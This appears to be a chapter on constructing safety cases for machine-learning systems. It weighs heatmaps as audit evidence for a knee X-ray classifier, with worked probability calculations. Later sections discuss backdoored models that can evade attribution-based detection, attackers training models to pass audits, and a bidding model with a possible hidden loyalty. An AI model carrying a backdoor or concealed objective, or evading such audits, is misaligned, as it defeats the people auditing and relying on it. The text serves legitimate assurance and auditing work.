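An audit should end in a decision, such as whether the hospital may use the knee classifier. The people who decide usually didn't run the tests, so a safety case records for them which claim each result supports and how strongly.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "Adding or removing the hospital tag changes at most 1% of diagnoses." Evidence is a result that others can check, such as a test in which adding the tag changed the diagnosis for 8 of 2,000 films. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it would have to state that the 2,000 films are a fair sample of those the hospital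 takes, and that a pasted tag affects the model the same way a real one does.

Many makers of automated vehicles publish safety reports, but Loba and colleagues find that these often only imply how the evidence leads to the conclusion. They recommend Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that links each claim to its supporting claims, its evidence and the context in which it holds. Readers can then see which claims have no support.

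A defeater is a reason why evidence may fail to support a claim. Suppose an auditor offers 50 heatmaps in which the tag is dark as evidence that the classifier ignores the tag. One defeater is that the auditor computed the heatmaps from logits, which can hide the tag's effect on the probabilities. Another is that all 50 films came from one scanner. The auditor can answer a defeater by adding evidence or narrowing the claim, for instance to that scanner. If neither is possible, the safety case should list the defeater as unresolved so the hospital can decide whether to accept the doubt.

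Loba and colleagues also separate risk arguments from confidence arguments. A risk argument explains how the design and its safeguards keep harm acceptably rare. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust a step in the risk argument, such as the choice of test images. An auditor's heatmaps normally belong in a confidence argument, because computing a heatmap doesn't make the classifier safer. But if a product shows the radiologist a heatmap with every diagnosis, and the supplier claims that radiologists catch more errors with it than without it, the heatmap is a safeguard and belongs in the risk argument. The supplier then has to show that the claim is true.

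### What current guidance asks for

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed public guide to assuring a machine-learned component. It divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case.

The process starts from the hazards of the whole system and turns them into testable requirements. For a self-driving car, the system might be required to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. The corresponding requirement for the model is that the box it draws around each pedestrian is no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. For a model that screens X-rays for cancer, the requirements would probably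 include true and false positive rates that take into account how well human experts do and how closely they check the model's output.

Every such requirement needs at least one verification activity, carried out independently of the developers on data they haven't seen. AMLAS describes two main kinds of verification, testing and formal proof. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS safety requirements are always based on performance and robustness. A heatmap measures neither, so it can't verify that a box is the right size or that a false positive rate is low enough.

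Explanations have a small place in AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that verifying a property such as interpretability may require experts to evaluate the explanations. Their example is an eye-scan system that maps the tissues before it makes a diagnosis. Testers could show clinicians the maps without the diagnoses to check that the maps are interpretable. An auditor could do the same with heatmaps, but the test would measure only whether people can read them, so a heatmap that traces edges might do well. The guidance also allows other verification methods if the developer argues for them in the safety case, so it doesn't rule out heatmaps.

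AMLAS is demanding even without heatmaps. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian-detecting emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

Two vehicle-industry documents address the safety argument as a whole. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Loba and colleagues cite it to support their view that a developer must build a coherent argument and not merely collect test reports. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable but, as they point out, doesn't prescribe how to construct one. Under either document, heatmaps would need an argument that connects them to a risk.

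Guidance for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is newer and less settled. Lee and colleagues describe templates for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as conducting serious cyberattacks, or that safeguards against misuse are good enough. They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related methods. Around 40 explicitly used empirical evidence, such as tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), but only six explicitly used what the review calls mechanistic evidence, which includes attribution.

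The review also found that many safety cases claim a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing that the baseline is safe. They often don't state how independent or recent their evidence is, and at most 10% of the studies link claims to monitoring after deployment. This matters for heatmaps because a supplier may update a model without notice, which would leave the safety case with heatmaps of an older version.

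### Explanations as safety evidence

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, set out what a safety case should establish before it relies on an explanation. The method must explain the right thing and do so faithfully. The explanation must reach the right people in a format they can understand, at the right time and in the right setting.

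A heatmap of a knee film does well on most of this list. The software can show it beside the diagnosis, in the clinic, to a radiologist who is used to reading pictures. The weak point is the method used to make it. A faithful heatmap would show the radiologist whether the tag changed the diagnosis, but the planted-fault tests found methods that gave similar heatmaps for models that used the tag and models that didn't. Good presentation could make this worse by encouraging people to rely on the map.

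Ward and Habli cite work showing that even explanations that match a model closely can mislead people, because they don't capture causes, several different explanations may match the model equally well, and a small change to the input can change the explanation a lot. They also distinguish global explanations from local ones. Global explanations describe the whole model and can support reasoning about all its future outputs. Local explanations, including heatmaps, describe a single decision and help people investigate an incident or predict what the model will do in a specific situation.

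Their main example is the same eye-scan system, in which one network turns the scan into a tissue map and a second network makes the diagnosis from that map. Neither network is interpretable by itself, but the two steps resemble the way clinicians work. This design is much stronger evidence than a heatmap added afterwards, because it removes many of the routes for a shortcut and a heatmap removes none. The second network receives only the tissue map, so a label on the scan could influence the diagnosis only by changing the map, which a clinician can inspect. The map could still carry small distortions that nobody notices.

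How good an explanation has to be also depends on its purpose. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* contrasts a project that must explain accidents after they occur, perhaps for legal reasons, with one in which an accident is unacceptable and developers need to predict the model's behaviour beforehand. Heatmaps are better suited to the first. After a wrong diagnosis, the investigator has the film that caused it and can edit the highlighted regions, whereas before deployment nobody knows which films will lead to wrong diagnoses.

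The strongest general argument for using explanations in a safety case is that medicine often lacks a specification to test against. For example, no document lists which pixels a classifier should use to recognise arthritis. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) shows how explanations could supply some of the missing evidence, using a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. A doctor who sees that the model relies on an irrelevant measurement can object even though no requirement mentions it. The paper concludes that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves.

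Its argument transfers only partly to images. A ventilator record has named variables, so an explanation can identify "respiratory rate" as important and a doctor will understand it. A bright patch on a knee X-ray could reflect the width of the joint space, the texture of the bone or the sharpness of the film. The 2021 survey *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* accepts that explanations are important for safety, but warns that saliency maps and LIME are approximations that can mislead and should be used in medicine only with great care.

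A safety case should also record which model, version and settings produced each heatmap. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) states that Zech and colleagues proved that a pneumonia network relied on hospital-specific artefacts, but Zech and colleagues' heatmap of the metal token came from the network trained to identify hospitals. If a safety case cited that heatmap as evidence about the pneumonia network, the mismatch between the networks would be a defeater.

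Other kinds of explanation fit more easily into a safety case. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, explain a camera system's errors by the conditions in which they occur. Their software sorts images into groups with similar weather, scenery, time of day and image quality, and learns rules that predict which groups lead to errors. One group might be clear weather on a city street in daytime. For a group with $n$ images and an observed error rate $\gamma$, the margin of error is

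$$\Delta = v\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{n}}$$

where $v$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the system makes 20 errors on 1,000 images, the rate is 2% and the upper limit is about 2.9%. The developer still has to show how often an error leads to a hazard, but the result can go straight into a claim about where the car may drive. The same rules can run in the car as a monitor that warns of unreliable conditions. They don't reveal the network's mechanism. For this claim they don't need to.

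### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must include information on accuracy, robustness and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

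Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid to interpreting the output. It doesn't require a heatmap or treat one as proof of safety. A supplier could offer heatmaps as one such tool, but heatmaps that often highlight the wrong region could make the output harder to interpret correctly.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A knee classifier regulated as a medical device would probably come under the later date.

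Ward and Habli note that some lawyers read a right to an explanation into Europe's General Data Protection Regulation of 2018, while others argue that its wording is too imprecise to create one. Britain's medicines regulator and NHS England published a joint report on explainability in 2025. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) cites that report and proposes a framework for including explainability in the health service's clinical safety work.

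### What 300 heatmaps can reveal

How much a review of heatmaps is worth depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a shortcut affects a share $p$ of images, and a reviewer who sees the heatmap of an affected image notices the shortcut with probability $s$. A randomly chosen heatmap then reveals the shortcut with probability $ps$ and fails to reveal it with probability $1-ps$. If the images are independent, all $n$ heatmaps fail with probability $(1-ps)^n$, so the chance of finding the shortcut is

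$$1-(1-ps)^n$$

The table assumes that the reviewer notices half of the affected heatmaps, so $s = 0.5$.

| Share of images affected | Chance that 300 heatmaps reveal the shortcut | Heatmaps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | About 59,900 |

A review of 300 heatmaps is a reasonable way to look for a shortcut that affects one film in ten, but it would almost certainly miss one that affects one film in 10,000. At a minute per heatmap, a 95% chance of finding the rarer shortcut would take about 500 hours of review. The rarer shortcut can still matter, because a hospital that takes 50,000 knee films a year would have about five affected patients, and they might all belong to the same small group.

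By the same formula, if the reviewer finds nothing in 300 heatmaps and $s$ really is 0.5, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the shortcut affects no more than about 2% of films. That limit is about twice as high as when a named cue is added to 300 films and no diagnosis changes, because software detects every changed diagnosis.

The value of $s$ is the weakest part of the calculation, which assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to notice the shortcut in every affected heatmap. Some shortcuts are much easier to see than others. Suppose that half of all shortcuts are tags and marks, which the reviewer always notices, and the other half are differences in blur or contrast, which the reviewer never notices. The average $s$ is still 0.5, but for a shortcut that affects 1% of images, the chance of success with 300 heatmaps falls from 78% to 48%, and it can never exceed 50% however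 many heatmaps the reviewer sees. The auditor should therefore measure $s$ separately for each kind of cue, using planted shortcuts and reviewers who don't know what they are.

Choosing images well can help more than adding more of them. If a shortcut affects 1% of all films but 5% of those from a portable scanner, heatmaps of 300 films from that scanner would reveal it with a probability above 99.9%, still with $s = 0.5$. The auditor could draw separate samples from each scanner, hospital and patient group, and another from films that the model got wrong. The safety case would then have to include a separate result for each sample, because the combined sample would no longer represent ordinary use.

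### What passing a backdoor test is worth

If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the sample, $p$ is zero, so the formula gives zero for any number of heatmaps. Denain and Steinhardt looked for side effects on clean images by comparing models with reference models, and detected between one in six and four in six of the backdoored ones.

Suppose the auditor believes, before testing, that the model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. If $\pi$ is that chance, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance of a backdoor in a model that passes the test is

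$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Of 10,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor. A test with a detection rate of 4/6 and no false alarms would catch about 67 of them. The other 33 or so would pass, as would the 9,900 models without a backdoor, so about 0.34% of the models that passed would have one.

| Attribution method | Backdoored models detected | Chance of a backdoor after passing | Range, using the 95% interval for the detection rate |
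|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 0.83% | 0.36% to 1.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 0.50% | 0.12% to 0.88% |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 0.34% | 0.04% to 0.78% |

These rates all come from the same six models. The 95% intervals for the detection rates run from 0.4% to 64% for integrated gradients, from 12% to 88% for Grad-CAM and from 22% to 96% for guided backpropagation. If the true rate for integrated gradients is at the low end of its interval, a pass with that method leaves the auditor's estimate almost unchanged.

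Assuming no false alarms is also generous. With Denain and Steinhardt's false-alarm rate of about 1 in 13, the chance after passing is 0.90% for integrated gradients and 0.36% for guided backpropagation. False alarms make little difference here, but they would be a bigger problem for an auditor who had to investigate every flagged model.

The auditor's starting estimate of the chance of a backdoor matters more than any of this. If the model comes from an unknown source and that estimate is 20%, a pass with guided backpropagation lowers it only to 7.7%. Good records of who trained the model, and on what data, could justify a much lower starting estimate. If an attacker has trained the model to pass the test, the detection rate could be close to zero, whatever it was for the six.

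Even used together, the three methods could miss a backdoor. They all depend on the same side effects, so they would all miss a backdoor that has none on clean images. The chance that all three miss a backdoor may therefore be higher than the 5/6 × 3/6 × 2/6, or about 14%, expected if they failed independently.

### A worked argument for the knee classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to use the knee classifier on frontal films from its four scanners, with a radiologist also reading every film. In the safety case, the top claim about shortcuts is "In this use, shortcuts do not cause an unreasonable number of wrong diagnoses." Five claims support it.

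- A: The list of cues to test includes those most likely to matter.
- B: No cue on the list changes more than 1% of diagnoses when someone adds or removes it.
- C: The edited films are a fair substitute for real ones.
- D: The classifier meets its accuracy requirements on films from each scanner.
- E: The hospital will notice if a new cue appears.

The limit of 1% needs a justification. The hospital might base it on how often its radiologists disagree with one another and how often they correct the classifier.

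For claim B, the auditor adds the tag to 2,000 untagged films, which changes 8 diagnoses (0.4%), and removes it from 2,000 tagged films, which changes 11 (0.55%). The upper bounds of the 95% intervals are about 0.8% for adding the tag and just under 1% for removing it. Blank rectangles of the same size change about as many diagnoses as the tag. The tag's effect therefore stays within the limit, though only narrowly in the removal test.

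A defeater for this evidence is that the software draws the tag more sharply than a real tag appears on film. The auditor answers it under claim C by X-raying an artificial knee made for testing scanners, with and without a real tag. If the real tag changes the classifier's score by the same amount as a pasted tag does, the pasted tag is a reasonable substitute. Claim D rests on ordinary accuracy tests, and claim E on monthly checks of the films and the error rate.

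The heatmaps support claim A. The auditor already has a list of cues from radiographers and the training data, and wants to know whether the list has gaps. Two reviewers look at heatmaps of 400 films, 100 from each scanner, using a method that has found planted tags in similar networks. In 9 films, the heat is on a small metal ball beside the knee. Technicians place the ball there so that surgeons can measure the joint accurately before replacing it. Most patients awaiting a knee replacement have severe arthritis, so the ball would be a good shortcut.

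The auditor adds the ball to 1,000 films without one, and 46 diagnoses change (4.6%), compared with 3 for a plain grey disc. This exceeds the 1% limit, so claim B is false for the longer list. The supplier could retrain the classifier on films in which the ball is unrelated to the diagnosis. The hospital could instead exclude films with a ball and leave them to the radiologist. The top claim would then apply only to films without a ball, and the hospital would need evidence that its software reliably detects the ball. Lee and colleagues use the term "constrained claim" for a claim that holds only within stated operating limits.

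The auditor can see what the heatmaps contributed by deleting them from the finished argument and checking which claims lose support. Claims B, C and D keep all their support, because the edits and accuracy tests don't depend on the heatmaps. Claim A becomes weaker, because the list of cues now rests only on the radiographers and the training data. The ball stays on the list because the editing test showed that it matters. Someone could have found it earlier by asking why some films contained it, but in this example nobody did.

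If the reviewers had found no unexpected heat, the heatmaps would have added less. The auditor could have reported that two reviewers with a measured success rate looked at 400 films and found no new cue. As in the calculation above, this would make a common, visible shortcut unlikely but would not rule out rare or invisible ones.

The same structure suits a pedestrian detector. If heatmaps of correctly detected pedestrians often highlight the crossing's stripes, the auditor should test the detector on pedestrians away from crossings and on crossings with worn paint. The safety case would report how many pedestrians the detector misses in each situation. The auditor can compare those counts with a requirement about missed pedestrians, while the heatmaps only explain why the auditor chose those situations.

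### Grading heatmaps against the six claims

The grades in this table are for heatmaps alone, made with a method that has passed both the weight-randomization test and a planted-fault test on similar models. The grades are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Audit claim | Grade | Main defeaters | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This region influenced this output | Moderate | Heat in the wrong place; redundant cues; effects hidden by the choice of output | An edit to the region, with a control |
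| 2. The model relies on a named cue | Weak | Normal models may highlight the same cue; a few films don't give a rate | Rates for adding and removing the cue on a random sample |
| 3. The model does not rely on a named cue | Very weak | The heatmap may miss the cue; the cue may have no location; the sample may omit a group | The same rates for every relevant group, with a stated tolerance |
| 4. The model relies on no unlisted shortcut | Very weak | Rare cues; cues that reviewers can't see | Data from other hospitals, accuracy by group, and a blind search with planted shortcuts |
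| 5. The model has no backdoor | Almost none | The trigger is absent; the attacker may have prepared for the test | Records of data and training, trigger inversion, and monitoring |
| 6. The model has no hidden objective | None | Honest and biased models can have the same heatmap; nobody has tested the method on this fault | Behavioural tests across tasks, control models, and limits on what the system can do |

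Claim 1 gets the best grade because it covers only what a heatmap is meant to compute. But an edit takes seconds and gives better evidence, so a safety case has little reason to rely on a heatmap where an edit is possible.

Claims 2 and 3 differ because a dark region can have more than one meaning. If the tag is bright in the suspect model's heatmaps and dark in those of several reference models, the auditor has some reason to believe that the suspect uses it. If the tag is dark in both sets of heatmaps, the suspect may ignore the tag, or it may have another cue that is enough without the tag. An auditor should therefore never offer dark heatmaps as the main evidence for claim 3.

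Heatmaps are better at refuting claim 4 than at supporting it. The metal ball disproved the claim for the knee classifier once the auditor confirmed its effect. To support the claim, the auditor can report a search with a known detection rate. Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance of an unlisted shortcut at 30%, and a colleague using the same search has found 14 of 20 planted shortcuts. If the search then finds nothing in the real model, the chance falls to about 11%, with a range of 5% to 19% given the uncertainty in the detection rate. This estimate holds only if the real shortcuts are like the planted ones and the search rarely raises false alarms.

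Claim 5 might get a slightly better grade if the auditor has triggered images, but these exist only if the model has a backdoor, so they again help to refute the claim. To support it, the auditor needs tests that search for triggers. TrojAI found that such tests transfer poorly between domains, which is a defeater for any detection rate measured on photographs and applied to X-rays.

Heatmaps don't count as evidence for Claim 6 because no published auditing game has used them on a model that takes images as input. If a heatmap suggests a behavioural test, the safety case should cite the test as the evidence.

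An auditor can avoid some of the difficulty with claims 4, 5 and 6 by replacing them with narrower claims. Lee and colleagues' templates include claims that depend on restricting what a system can do, such as that a model can use only approved tools or that it can't start a task without a person's instruction. The claim about tools needs evidence about the software around the model, which people can inspect. A claim that the model itself has no lasting goals is much harder to support, because that software doesn't enforce it.

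Current methods can't prove that the bidding model, for example, has no hidden loyalty to Norvale. But the company could remove names, logos and letterheads from every bid before the model reads it, and have a person restore them after the model has ranked the offers. The company could then claim that the ranking doesn't depend on the supplier's identity. The main defeater is that the model might recognise Norvale from its wording or product codes. The auditor can test for that by training another model to guess the supplier from the redacted bids. If its guesses are no better than chance, the redacted bids contain little that could trigger a preference for Norvale, although a stronger model might still detect a clue that this one missed.
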